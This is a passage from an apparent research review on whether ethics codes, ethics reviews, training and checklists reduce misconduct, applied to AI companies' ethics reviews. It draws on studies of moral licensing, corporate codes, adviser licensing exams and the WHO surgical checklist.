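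There is much less evidence on whether people stop seeing an ethical decision. Sooy's doctoral thesis, *How The Prospect of Fault Influences Managers' Compliance* (2016), tested this with 480 people recruited online. Each played a manager in either an adaptation of the 1999 pollution dilemma or a scenario about disclosing bad news before a share offering. Sooy varied the penalty for breaking the rules. When the penalty fell on the manager personally, participants who would also have to admit fault were more likely to see an ethical decision than those who would only pay a fine, and they complied more often. This supports the idea that the form of a penalty affects how people see the decision. Every participant faced some penalty, so the experiment could not show whether a weak penalty is worse than none.

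Sooy also let participants choose between minimal and full compliance. People who expected social consequences, such as a damaged reputation, tended to comply more often and more fully. Those who expected financial costs also complied more often, but tended to do only the minimum. These are correlations, because Sooy measured these expectations and did not assign them. If AI teams behave similarly, fining them for missing assessments would increase the number of assessments but lower their quality.

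Cason and Raymond (2010) found evidence against the idea that describing a task in ethical terms makes people more honest by keeping ethics in view. They ran a laboratory market in emissions permits, in which participants reported their own "emissions" and sometimes faced an inspection and a fine. Some participants read instructions that described the task in environmental terms, and others read neutral instructions. Compliance was significantly lower with the environmental wording. A company therefore can't assume that mentioning harm throughout a form will make people fill it in more truthfully.

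Students' behavior may also be a poor guide to how managers behave. The National Academies review describes an experiment by Wit and Wilke in which participants played managers of a chemical company who could store waste cheaply or treat it. Among 124 undergraduates, it made no difference whether rewards and penalties came from the government or the parent company. Among 239 real managers, rewards from the parent company were highly effective, while rewards from the government were counterproductive. A company's own review may therefore have an advantage over an outside regulator if it can offer rewards.

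How far these experiments apply to an AI ethics review depends on the consequences of a bad answer. Chui and Grieder (2019) describe formal sanctioning systems as standardised, visible procedures that detect behaviour and punish or reward it. An advisory review does neither, so experiments on weak penalties have little bearing on it. They are more relevant if the company attaches a small penalty to an ethical problem, such as a one-week delay for any product that a team classes as a sensitive use. A product manager may then consider only whether the classification is worth a week's delay, and not whether it is correct.

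### Ford's recall reviews

*Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (1992), Dennis Gioia's account of his time at Ford, describes something like ethical fading inside a working review process. Gioia joined the company in 1972 and soon became its recall coordinator. He writes that his office searched reports of faults and accidents for cases that might justify a recall. A few of the reports concerned the Pinto, a small car with its fuel tank behind the rear axle, which had caught fire after low-speed rear-end collisions.

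Before recommending a recall, the office normally looked for a fault that recurred often and a component that had clearly caused it. The Pinto reports were few, and no particular part seemed to have failed. Gioia then saw a burnt-out Pinto at a company depot, which disturbed him enough to raise the case with his colleagues. After discussing the usual criteria, everyone at the meeting, including Gioia, voted against recommending a recall. Ford recalled the car in 1978, three years after Gioia left.

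Gioia writes that before he joined Ford he would have said that the company had a duty to recall the car, and that he later taught his students the same. While he held the job, he noticed no strong ethical side to the case. His account closely fits the three phases that Rees and colleagues describe. Gioia himself attributes the change in his thinking to scripts, the routines that people learn for familiar situations. His script let him process many cases quickly, but it had no step for asking what Ford owed to the people in the cars.

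This is one man's memory of events from almost twenty years earlier. A simpler reading is also possible, that the criteria alone were at fault. A reviewer who saw the ethical question clearly might still have voted no, because the rules required a pattern and he had reports of only a handful of fires. On either reading, the criteria excluded a rare but severe harm. An AI company could repeat the mistake if it acts on complaints only once they reach a certain number. Three reports that a chatbot encouraged someone to self-harm would not meet a threshold designed for billing errors, but they would meet a separate criterion for severity.

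An ethics review should be less prone to fading than Ford's procedure because it covers harm to people, not only defective parts. But its staff can also develop scripts. Someone who reads hundreds of assessments a year will learn which phrases usually lead to approval, and may end up just checking for them. Rotating reviewers, or having them talk to a few of the people a product affects, might slow this. None of the experiments above tested either remedy.

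### Moral credits and moral credentials

Researchers explain moral licensing in two ways. The first explanation is that good deeds earn moral credits, like deposits in a bank. A person can spend these credits on an act she knows is wrong and still feel that her balance is positive. The second is that a good deed gives her moral credentials, which change how she sees her next act. If she has proved that she is not prejudiced, a questionable choice may not seem prejudiced to her.

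Suppose the head of the hiring-software team has spent two months on a thorough impact assessment, and a late test shows a problem with older applicants. If she is drawing on credits, she knows she ought to report the result but feels she has already done enough for ethics. If she is relying on credentials, she concludes that someone as careful as she is would have noticed a real problem, so the result must be noise. A reviewer might counter the credentials by asking her to justify in writing why she left the result out. This would help less with credits, because she already knows she should report it.

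Research on moral licensing grew quickly after Monin and Miller published three studies in 2001. Participants given the chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were more likely to express discriminatory views in a later, hypothetical hiring task. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, give the example of a personnel manager who objects to a set of racist statements and then feels free to prefer a white applicant over an equally qualified black one.

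Other well-established theories predict the opposite. According to self-perception theory, people infer what they are like from what they do, so someone who has just behaved well should conclude that she is a good person and keep behaving well. Charities use a related method, the foot-in-the-door technique, asking for a small favour before a larger one. Foss and Dempsey, for example, found that people who had agreed to help promote a blood drive were more likely to sign up to give blood. An ethics review could therefore license bad conduct or encourage more good conduct, and a company cannot predict which from theory alone.

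### The shrinking estimate of the licensing effect

In 2015 Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg combined 91 studies of moral licensing, with 7,397 participants in total, and estimated the effect at *d* = 0.31. At that size, about 62% of people who had just done something good would behave worse than the average person who hadn't, compared with 50% if there were no effect. That difference would matter to a company, but the studies averaged only about 81 participants each. By a standard calculation, an experiment with two groups needs about 165 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. When most studies are much smaller than that and journals prefer positive results, the published studies tend to be those in which chance exaggerated the effect.

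Large replications raised doubts about moral licensing. Many laboratories jointly repeated Monin and Miller's work, with a total of 3,134 people, and found an effect size of 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. Two other sets of studies, with 801 and 1,274 participants, found no licensing.

Kuper and Bott used a slightly larger collection of studies than Blanken's, after fixing errors in it. One error, a confusion between two statistical measures, had turned an effect of about 0.5 into one of more than 3. They corrected for publication bias in two ways. The first, PET-PEESE, plots each study's effect against its imprecision, which is greater in small studies, then fits a line and extends it to where a perfectly precise study would lie. The second, a selection model, estimates how likely researchers are to publish statistically nonsignificant results and adjusts the average for the ones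 that are missing. PET-PEESE gave *d* = −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the selection model gave 0.18. Kuper and Bott think the first figure may be too low and the second too high.

*Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) pointed out another flaw in the earlier analyses. They had included only studies whose authors predicted licensing and left out studies with the same design whose authors expected consistency. Ferguson and colleagues included both kinds, which gave them 217 effects from 31,242 participants. They found reliable licensing only in studies that measured whether people did something bad, such as cheating (*g* = 0.25, on nearly the same scale as *d*), and not in studies that measured whether people did less good, such as giving less to charity. In foot-in-the-door studies with charitable requests, a first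 good act led to more good conduct, and that effect was larger (*g* = 0.44).

Ethics reviews are mostly concerned with bad conduct, such as hiding a test result or misdescribing a product, so the one condition in which Ferguson and colleagues found licensing is the relevant one. The foot-in-the-door result suggests that a reviewer could use consistency instead, by asking a team for something small, such as one extra line in the documentation, before asking for a more demanding safeguard. But those studies involve strangers agreeing to favours, and a team with a launch date may find the second request much easier to refuse.

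Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect*, examined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants to find out when licensing occurs. They reasoned that people care how they look to others, so a good deed should make them feel freer to act badly only if someone saw it. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated an effect of 0.51 when people were observed and −0.01 when they were not. The data were about nine times as likely if licensing occurs under observation as if it doesn't, and the evidence that it doesn't occur without observation was about equally strong. They also expected licensing to be weaker when the second act was unambiguously wrong, but found no such difference. This is slight evidence against the moral credentials explanation, which predicts that a good deed helps most when the later act could be interpreted innocently.

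Studies with observers may differ from studies without them in other ways. For instance, in-person experiments tend to be smaller than online ones, and small experiments are more vulnerable to the biases that Kuper and Bott describe. Rotella and colleagues' correction should remove some of this bias, but it can't make the two sets of studies comparable the way random assignment would. An experiment that randomly assigned several hundred participants to be observed and several hundred to be unobserved would be more convincing than another analysis of old studies.

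Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues took a more direct approach in *Moral Licensing*, which Donnelly presented in 2024. They ran preregistered replications of a random sample of the published experiments that could run online, each with 2.5 times the original number of participants. Of the 25 findings in the sample, 73% showed licensing and 4% showed consistency in the original studies. In the replications, 8% showed licensing, 20% showed consistency and the rest showed neither. Most of the original studies were too small to detect effects of the size found in the replications.

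| Evidence | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Blanken and colleagues, 91 studies | No correction in the main estimate | *d* = 0.31 |
| Kuper and Bott | PET-PEESE correction | *d* = −0.05 |
| Kuper and Bott | Selection model | *d* = 0.18 |
| Ferguson and colleagues | Studies that measured bad conduct | *g* = 0.25 |
| Rotella and colleagues | Observed, after correction | *g* = 0.51 |
| Rotella and colleagues | Unobserved, after correction | *g* = −0.01 |
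| Donnelly and colleagues | 25 findings repeated online | 8% showed licensing |

Most of these results would fit together if licensing depended on being observed. Donnelly and colleagues tested participants only online, where people usually answer alone, so Rotella and colleagues would predict that they would find little licensing. The audit therefore did not test licensing in front of an audience, where it looks most likely. Private licensing, in which people reward themselves for having been good when no one is watching, now has very little support. Licensing in front of an audience may be real, but so far the case for it depends on comparing studies that also differed in other ways.

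### Good works and the appearance of fairness inside firms

List and Momeni tested moral licensing outside the laboratory, on people who had an employer to cheat, in *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (2021). They hired more than 3,000 online workers, who did not know that they were in an experiment, and told some of them that their employer was giving to charity. The number who shirked their main task was at least a fifth higher among these workers than among the rest. Further versions of the experiment pointed to moral licensing as the cause.

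This is the closest of the licensing studies to corporate life, because the staff behaved badly after a good deed by their company. An AI company that publicises its ethics board might have a similar effect on engineers who have never dealt with the board. But the workers had a short job with an employer they would never meet, and some may have resented a donation that could have gone into their pay. The finding also fits poorly with the pattern in Rotella and colleagues' analysis, since people who shirk alone at home are almost entirely unobserved. A single field experiment doesn't settle the question, especially in a literature with such a poor replication record.

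A formal structure can also affect how people judge a company's conduct. *Presumed Fair* (Kaiser, Major and colleagues, 2013) reports six experiments on diversity structures, such as policies, training and awards. The participants, who were white people or men, read about organisations that had plainly treated ethnic minorities or women unfairly in hiring, pay or promotion. When the organisation had a diversity structure, participants thought it treated those groups more fairly, were less sensitive to evidence of discrimination, and reacted more harshly to people who complained of it.

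The participants took the structure as evidence about the organisation. This is reasonable up to a point, since a company with a diversity policy might well be fairer than one without, but they were wrong to keep relying on the policy when they had better evidence, such as the actual pay figures. Neither ethical fading nor moral licensing is needed to explain this, because the participants had no profit to protect and had done nothing good themselves.

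Executives and customers could easily make the same error about an AI review. Suppose an applicant complains that hiring software rejected her because of her age. A manager who knows the software passed an ethics review may conclude that the complaint is probably mistaken and not order a new test. Even an honest and competent review could do harm in this way, because it examined the software before launch and the customer may have changed how they use it since. The harm would be greater at a decoupled company, where staff fill in careful forms that have never affected a release.

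### How far the results apply to AI reviews

No experiment described here randomly assigned AI teams to an ethics review and then measured whether they behaved worse. The case for expecting harm therefore rests on analogy, and Kaiser's experiments are the closest one. They varied whether a formal structure existed while keeping the evidence of unfairness the same. When the structure existed, participants were in the same position as someone who hears a complaint about a product that has passed review. The main uncertainty is whether people presume that AI ethics boards work, as they do with diversity policies. Employees who see their company's board as a publicity exercise will not be reassured by it. A company can reduce the risk with little effort by leaving the review's approval out of the file when staff assess a later complaint, or by having them look at the new evidence before they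 see the approval.

The experiments on weak penalties support a narrower warning, that a company that attaches a small, predictable penalty to admitting a problem may get fewer admissions than one that attaches none. The evidence comes from hypothetical decisions, investment games and day-care centres, so the warning does not depend on any one setting. It is still uncertain whether ethical fading is the cause, but the warning would hold either way. The experiments give no reason to expect harm from a review that can stop a launch, since strong penalties reduced cheating in the same experiments.

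Moral licensing is the weakest of the arguments against ethics reviews. The corrected estimates range from no effect to a moderate one, and the moderate estimate applies only to people who are being observed. Reviewers and managers do observe ethics reviews, so licensing remains possible. But most teams complete a review because they have to, and a compulsory act gives people less sense of moral credit than a voluntary one.

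A company that already requires an impact assessment and a list of known defects before launch could test for licensing with little extra work. It could randomly assign half of its teams to complete the assessment first and the other half to complete the list first, then have independent testers count the defects each team left out. If licensing matters, teams that had just finished the assessment should leave out more. To detect an effect size as small as 0.18, the company would need about 485 teams in each group, which only the largest companies could manage. An effect size of 0.51 would require about 60 per group.

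## Surveys and company records on corporate codes and ethics programmes

Researchers have studied corporate codes of ethics for decades. Most of this work concerns ordinary misconduct, such as taking bribes, padding expenses or misleading customers. It is relevant to AI because an ethics review also depends on employees, such as product managers, describing products truthfully and following rules that take up their time. Many of the people surveyed had worked under their company's code for years, unlike participants in an hour-long experiment. The main drawback is that researchers rarely controlled which companies had a code.

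### Why studies of codes disagree

Kaptein and Schwartz (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, sorted 79 empirical findings on company codes by their result:

| Result | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Codes are effective | 28 | 35% |
| Weak positive relationship | 13 | 16% |
| No significant relationship | 26 | 33% |
| Mixed | 11 | 14% |
| Codes are counterproductive | 1 | 1% |

The count of studies narrowly favours codes, but it gives a study with 17 questionnaires the same weight as one with 10,000, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. The list also includes one work, a 1987 study of manufacturers by Mathews, under three different results.

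Part of the disagreement is about what a code is. Some researchers meant a statement of values and others a set of detailed rules. A few studied statements of values and concluded that codes fail because they are vague, but Kaptein and Schwartz point out that values are vague by definition. Researchers also disagreed about what a code should achieve. Some looked for less fraud or child labour, and others for a better corporate reputation.

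Questionnaires also generally gave more favourable results than other methods, and in 61% of the studies researchers asked people for their impressions of what happened in practice. Bowman, for example, asked one person at each of 650 companies whether the company's code helped to ensure sound conduct, and the answers were positive. In a 1980 survey, 91% of managers were satisfied with their company's code. An AI company that surveyed its managers about its ethics review might get a similar figure even if the review had never changed a product.

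Studies of students tended to be less favourable. Kaptein and Schwartz suggest this is because students often read a code and make decisions immediately afterwards, as in the ACM experiment, whereas a code at work may influence people more slowly.

Only four of the studies used records of conduct or its consequences. In one, Kaptein and Wempe found that damage to company vehicles at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport fell by 25% in the six months after the airport introduced a code. Damage records are better evidence than opinions, but the study had no second airport for comparison, so the code may not have been the cause. Kaptein also had a professional interest in codes, because he had helped more than 40 companies develop theirs as a director at KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm. Even so, he and Schwartz concluded that asking people whether their own code works is not an adequate scientific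 test.

### Having a code, enforcing it and supporting it

A meta-analysis improves on counting results because it combines the sizes of the effects and gives more weight to the more precise studies. Schell-Busey (2009), in *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, did this for 36 studies published before 2004. She separated what people thought of an act, what they said they would do, and what they did. She also separated individuals' own conduct from their company's, which researchers usually learned about from employees. These are her main estimates:

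| What differed | Outcome | Estimate (95% confidence interval) | Results combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company has a code | Individuals' judgements | *d* = 0.19 (0.00 to 0.37) | 11 |
| Company has a code | Individuals' intentions | *d* = 0.28 (0.01 to 0.55) | 5 |
| Company has a code | Individuals' behaviour | *d* = 0.20 (0.09 to 0.31) | 8 |
| Company has a code | Company's behaviour | *d* = 0.17 (0.04 to 0.31) | 10 |
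| Code is enforced or not | Individuals' judgements | *d* = 0.18 (−0.07 to 0.42) | 4 |
| Code is enforced or not | Individuals' intentions | *d* = 0.38 (−0.003 to 0.76) | 3 |
| Employees' rating of enforcement | Company's behaviour | *r* = 0.14 (0.01 to 0.28) | 2 |
| Top managers support ethics or not | Individuals' intentions | *d* = 0.01 (−0.18 to 0.19) | 2 |
| Employees' rating of that support | Company's behaviour | *r* = 0.23 (0.17 to 0.29) | 5 |

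The estimates marked *r* are correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and are on a different scale from *d*. A correlation of 0.23 means that management support accounts for about 5% of the variation in companies' reported behaviour.

People in companies with a code behave slightly better on average than people in companies without one. The effect size is *d* = 0.20, which means that about 58% of people in companies with a code would behave better than the average person in a company without one, compared with 50% if there were no difference. This estimate is fragile because eight unpublished studies that found no effect would be enough to halve it, and Schell-Busey found no unpublished studies she could include.

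Codes also seem to influence judgements more reliably than behaviour. In studies that randomly assigned people to see a code or not, the estimated effect was 0.49 on judgements and 0.12 on behaviour, and the latter was not statistically significant. Each estimate is based on only three results, so the gap could be due to chance, but it fits the earlier experiments, where the evidence was also stronger for noticing problems than for acting on them.

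The results for top management support depend heavily on the method. Employees who rated their top managers highly for supporting ethics also tended to report better conduct in their company. But when Simpson randomly varied whether managers in a fictional scenario supported ethical behaviour, readers' intentions hardly changed. Schell-Busey's explanation is that support is a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no measure loses information. That would apply if Simpson had split a rating scale in two, but she assigned the support herself. It is more plausible that a sentence in a story influences people less than years of working under a particular executive.

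The correlation may also come partly from the questionnaire, because the same employee often rated both the managers and the company's conduct. An employee who likes her employer may rate both favourably, and one who has just missed a promotion may rate both unfavourably. This would produce a correlation even if managers had no influence on conduct. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking one group of employees about the managers and another about misconduct.

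*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), a larger meta-analysis of unethical choices at work, was more negative about codes alone. After controlling for other features of the workplace, it found that having a code had no detectable effect, while strong enforcement was associated with fewer unethical choices. This is compatible with Schell-Busey's small positive estimates, because companies with codes are also more likely to train staff and punish violations, and a simple comparison would include some of the effect of those measures. The evidence for enforcement is not very strong either. *Good apples in good barrels*, a later article on how personality affects responses to enforcement, notes that the meta-analytic finding comes from a limited number of studies.

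Pressure from a manager can easily outweigh a code. In a 1982 experiment by Ford and colleagues, participants imagined that their boss had made a large error in a report, which made a break-even project look very profitable. The boss asked them to sign the false version and destroy the real figures. Some participants read that the company's code granted amnesty to any employee who told the boss's superior the truth, and the others read that the code did not cover the situation. The two groups' decisions differed by only 3%. Kaptein and Schwartz object that this shows only that the manager had more influence, not that codes are useless. The objection is fair, but the result should still worry a company that relies on its code to help when a manager wants to hide a bad test result.

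### Testing the wording of a code

In early 2015, researchers ran an online experiment at a European multinational to test whether the wording of a corporate code matters. They invited 4,659 managers, of whom 1,005 took part, and randomly assigned the participants to eleven groups. One group received no code. Each of the others received a version of a fictional company's code, which was based on the multinational's own rules. For example, one version had pictures of good conduct, another had examples of misconduct, and a third left very little room for interpretation.

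The managers then rated how likely they were to do the wrong thing in four dilemmas, which concerned a luxury trip, travel expenses, inside information and a business dinner. Total scores could range from 4 (least likely) to 24. The average was 7.61 without a code and 6.57 with one, an effect of about *d* = 0.31.

| Version of the code | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| No code | 7.61 |
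| Pictures of misconduct | 7.07 |
| Examples of good conduct | 7.02 |
| Little room for interpretation, signed by the board | 6.46 |
| Pictures of good conduct | 6.15 |
| Little room for interpretation, unsigned | 6.05 |

The experiment is reasonable evidence that receiving a code had a modest effect, but almost no evidence that one design was better than another. The researchers concluded that a code's design makes the difference, not its mere existence, because some versions did significantly better than no code and others did not. Showing this would have required comparing the codes with one another. A test across all ten versions, calculated from the group averages and standard deviations, gives *F* = 0.97. This statistic compares the differences between groups with the variation inside them, and it is typically about 1 when the groups differ only by chance.

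Even the modest effect may not be due to the code alone. Managers who received a code also completed a short training exercise on it just before seeing the dilemmas, while the control group did not. The company already had a rule that prescribed the right answer to each of the four dilemmas, so managers could answer by applying a rule. The ACM code, by contrast, mostly offers general principles, and developers who read it answered much like those who had not. An AI company may therefore get more from a specific rule, such as "software that ranks job applicants always goes to full assessment", than from a commitment to fairness. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and nobody has directly compared specific rules with general principles.

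The managers also said how likely they would be to report a colleague who misused company property and a superior who demanded a kickback. Those who had attended training on a specific subject, such as corruption, were more willing to report than those who had not, by about 0.6 points on a scale from 2 to 12. General training made no clear difference. The company did not assign training at random, so managers in jobs with a high risk of corruption may have received more training and also been more alert to the problem.

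### Codes as part of an ethics programme

An ethics programme combines a code with other measures, such as training, an ethics office, a confidential reporting line and procedures for investigating complaints. The one counterproductive result in Kaptein and Schwartz's list comes from the Ethics Resource Center, an American research organisation, which found in 1994 that employees had a worse opinion of conduct at work if their company had a code without supporting measures. Their opinion was better if the company also had training and an ethics office, which suggests that the combination might matter. Employees may regard an unsupported code as a sign of distrust, or as protection for senior managers if somebody breaks the law.

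In a 2015 study of 5,065 employees of US companies, Kaptein found that people observed less unethical behaviour at companies whose ethics programmes had more components. He regards the code as the foundation of a programme because it supplies the content for the other components. The result is encouraging, but companies with more components probably differ in other ways too, such as having more money or managers who take ethics more seriously.

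Observed misconduct is also an awkward measure of a programme's success, because good training should help employees recognise misconduct they would previously have overlooked. The number of observations could therefore rise while conduct improves. An AI company that teaches its engineers to look for discriminatory errors should expect more reports of them in the first year. To find out whether the errors themselves have become more common, it could have outside testers examine a fixed sample of products each year, using the same methods, and compare their results with the number of internal reports.

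Nearly half of 100 empirical papers on corporate codes published between mid-2005 and mid-2016 examined what the codes contained. Many codes, especially at American and Canadian companies, focused more on protecting the company from its employees than on the harm the company might do to others. One Swiss company drastically cut the topics covered in its draft code for suppliers because its legal department had reservations. A code written mainly to protect the company could forbid an engineer to leak the results of a safety test without requiring anyone to act on them.

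The effect of a code also depends on who can suspend it. Before the energy company Enron collapsed, its directors waived parts of its code of ethics so that the chief financial officer could profit from deals with the company. The US Congress responded in 2002 by requiring public companies to disclose whether they have a code and whether they have waived it for senior managers. Similar disclosure would suit an AI company's release rules. If executives can waive a required assessment, a published record of each waiver would show how often they do so.

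### What company records show

Official records don't rely on employees to rate their own employer, but they have other weaknesses. In the study that Kaptein and Schwartz list three times, Mathews compared the codes of US manufacturers with civil actions that four federal agencies brought against them between 1973 and 1980. (Kaptein and Schwartz report 485 companies, and Schell-Busey reports 337.) She found a slight relationship between codes and illegal behaviour that was not statistically significant.

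McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers (2002) looked at whole compliance programmes instead of only codes. They compared companies' programmes with their records of workplace safety violations and also found no significant benefit.

These results do not prove that codes and programmes are ineffective, because companies often adopt them in response to trouble. Suppose a company has ten violations a year, adopts a code under pressure from regulators, and then has eight a year. A competitor without a code has four every year. A researcher who compares the two companies after the code is adopted will find twice as many violations at the company with the code, although the code reduced its violations by a fifth. Regulators may also watch that company more closely because of its earlier trouble, and so detect more of its remaining violations.

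The best solution is to follow companies before and after they adopt a code, along with similar companies that don't adopt one. Kaptein and Schwartz recommended following several companies over time, but then knew of only three studies that had tracked a code's effects this way.

Schell-Busey's data also suggest that surveys exaggerate the benefits of an ethical workplace. The correlation between top management support and company behaviour was 0.17 where researchers had checked their measure of conduct, for example against official data or a second employee's answers, and 0.26 where they hadn't. In the two studies that covered only illegal conduct, it was 0.06 and not statistically significant. There were only five studies in total, and those two were also the only ones limited to manufacturers, so industry might explain the low figure.

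### An exam for investment advisers

A change to a licensing exam offered a better test, because it altered how much ethics people had to study regardless of their employer's record. Many investment advisers in the US qualify by passing the Series 66, an exam with one section on technical subjects and another on rules and ethics, including an adviser's duty to put investors' interests before her own. The rules and ethics section made up 80% of the exam until the end of 2009 and 50% from January 2010.

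*Can ethics be taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) compared advisers who worked for the same employer in the same location and year but had taken different versions of the exam. Those who had passed the older version, which covered more ethics, were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct.

Comparing colleagues in the same office removes many of the differences between companies that weaken other studies, but not every difference between the advisers themselves. Some of those who qualified before 2010 had started work during a financial crisis, which might have made them more cautious. Kowaleski and colleagues conclude that a change in who chose to qualify does not fully explain their result. Randomly assigning the two exams would have settled the matter, but no regulator did so.

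The older exam may simply have taught advisers more rules, so they broke fewer by accident. To check this, the researchers looked separately at offences such as fraud and theft, which advisers would know were wrong without an exam. Walsh reports, in an article also called *Can ethics be taught?*, that the difference persisted for these offences. Sutherland suggests, in a press release from his business school, MIT Sloan, that training makes advisers value their reputation more and raises the psychological cost of misconduct.

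The exam influenced the least experienced advisers most. Those who had committed misconduct before, or who worked at firms where it was common, often behaved the same whichever version they had taken. This limits how much misconduct an exam can prevent, because previous offenders commit a disproportionate share of it. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, examined records for all US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that 7% had a record of misconduct, with more than 15% at some of the largest firms. Over a third of those with a record were repeat offenders, and previous offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

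An AI company would probably see a smaller effect from adding an ethics course. Advisers had to pass the exam to qualify, whereas an engineer can usually click through a course and return to work. Advisers also have well-defined legal duties to their clients, who complain when they lose money, but a job applicant wrongly rejected by a ranking system may never learn of the mistake. Both versions of the exam covered ethics, one more than the other, so the study does not show what a first course would achieve.

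For an AI company, the most useful result may be that advisers who had passed the older exam were more likely to leave employers going through a scandal, including Wells Fargo after the public learned that its staff had opened accounts without customers' permission. They were also 6.5% more likely to leave a firm before a major scandal there emerged. Ethics training may therefore cause a badly run company to lose some of the people most likely to object to its conduct. The directors of an AI company could watch for this by asking departing reviewers and engineers, through someone outside their line of management, whether they had objected to a release and what happened afterwards.

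## Trials and audits of checklists and review boards in medicine and research

Company records seldom show what would have happened without a code or a review. Hospital records are more useful because hospitals count deaths and infections whether or not anyone is studying a checklist. Researchers can compare those counts before and after a hospital introduces a procedure, without having to ask staff whether they think it works. Scientific conferences don't count harms, but some publish the papers they reject, so outsiders can compare a paper before and after a reviewer objected to it.

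### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals and in Ontario

The World Health Organization's (WHO) Surgical Safety Checklist has 19 items. The operating team stops to go through part of the list aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic, before the first incision, and before the patient leaves the room. Before the incision, for example, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon estimates how much blood the patient will lose, and the team confirms that the patient has received any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.

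*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) tested a checklist in eight hospitals, in cities as different as Seattle, Manila and Ifakara, Tanzania. Deaths fell by almost half and complications by more than a third. Within weeks, Britain's National Health Service started a national checklist programme. From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) then compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterwards.

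| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Cases before | 3,733 | 109,341 |
| Cases after | 3,955 | 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. The odds of death after the checklist were 0.91 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03), so the data are consistent with anything from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise. No hospital had a significant change in its death rate, but complications fell significantly at six hospitals and rose significantly at three.

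The hospitals nevertheless reported at least 98% compliance with the checklist across the province after June 2010. An AI company that completed its impact assessments at the same rate would probably call its review a success.

### Why the two results differ

Gawande, a surgeon who helped develop the checklist, correctly argues in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the Ontario study was too small to detect a modest benefit. If the fall in the death rate from 0.71% to 0.65% was real, about 64 fewer people died in the three months after adoption, which would be an important effect. But the study was easily large enough to detect a halving of deaths, and it did not find one.

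Ontario's hospitals may already have been too safe for a checklist to help much, according to AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency. Most of the Ontario patients went home on the day of their operation, and a fifth were having eye surgery, which is rarely fatal. Urbach and colleagues' figures for riskier patients count against this explanation. Among patients who stayed in hospital, 1.71% died before the checklist was introduced, slightly more than in the eight-hospital study, and 1.58% died afterwards. Among emergency patients, the rate fell from 4.51% to 4.12%. These are relative falls of about 8% and 9%, similar to the fall for everyone else.

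The explanation most relevant to AI companies is that surgical teams completed the checklist only on paper. Leape, a patient safety expert, wrote in an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* that the checklist probably failed because "it was not actually used". He argued that if a hospital requires a checklist, whoever does the paperwork will make sure every box is ticked. Ontario's hospitals typically asked an operating-room nurse to record whether the team had completed the checklist, and nobody independently checked.

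Researchers elsewhere have found much lower use than Ontario's hospitals reported. Gawande writes that almost all British hospitals reported adopting the checklist, but observers saw teams follow its critical elements in 9% of cases. In *Surgical Checklist Implementation Project*, Mayer, Sevdalis and colleagues had a full-time researcher collect data at each of five English hospitals. Teams completed at least one of the checklist's three parts in 96.7% of 6,714 operations, but all three in only 62.1%. They most often skipped the last part, which came when the anaesthetist wanted to take the patient to recovery and the others had to prepare for the next case. In *Beyond compliance*, Habtie, Feleke and colleagues (2025) combined 13 studies from various countries and estimated compliance at 73%.

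Poor compliance could explain the whole gap, but only if Ontario's hospitals, which reported 98% compliance, were wrong about more than half of their operations. This is possible, given what observers saw in Britain. Suppose the checklist cuts deaths by 47% when teams really use it, as in the eight hospitals. If Ontario's teams had really used it in 62% of operations, as the English teams did, deaths should have fallen by about 29%, which is outside the range that fits the Ontario data. Real use would have to be about 43% for the expected fall to be 20%, the edge of that range, and about 19% for it to match the best estimate of 9%.

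It is at least as likely that the eight-hospital study overestimated the benefit. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, replied to critics that the checklist's steps, even combined, could not be expected to halve deaths. Earlier research had suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of deaths after surgery. Many of the steps, such as marking the surgical site, had also been standard in North America for years.

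The eight hospitals had volunteered, and each had a local project leader and the support of its management. Staff may also have worked more carefully because they knew about the study. Haynes and colleagues found that results were no better when an observer was in the operating room, which is some evidence against this, but staff without an observer also knew that researchers were collecting their results.

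Figures for individual hospitals suggest that the checklist reduced complications at some and that something else did at others. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. At one hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics properly rose from 30% to 96%, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. The checklist plausibly caused much of that improvement. At another, teams carried out all six steps for 94% of patients both before and after adopting the checklist, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings, which nobody measured, may have helped, but the drop could also be due to chance or an unrelated change at the hospital.

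### Comparing complete and incomplete checklists

Mayer and colleagues found complications in 9.7% of operations in which the team completed the full checklist and 16.9% of those in which it completed none of it. After they adjusted for patients' age, health and type of operation, a full checklist was still associated with 43% lower odds of a complication. They found no effect on deaths, but there were few deaths to analyse.

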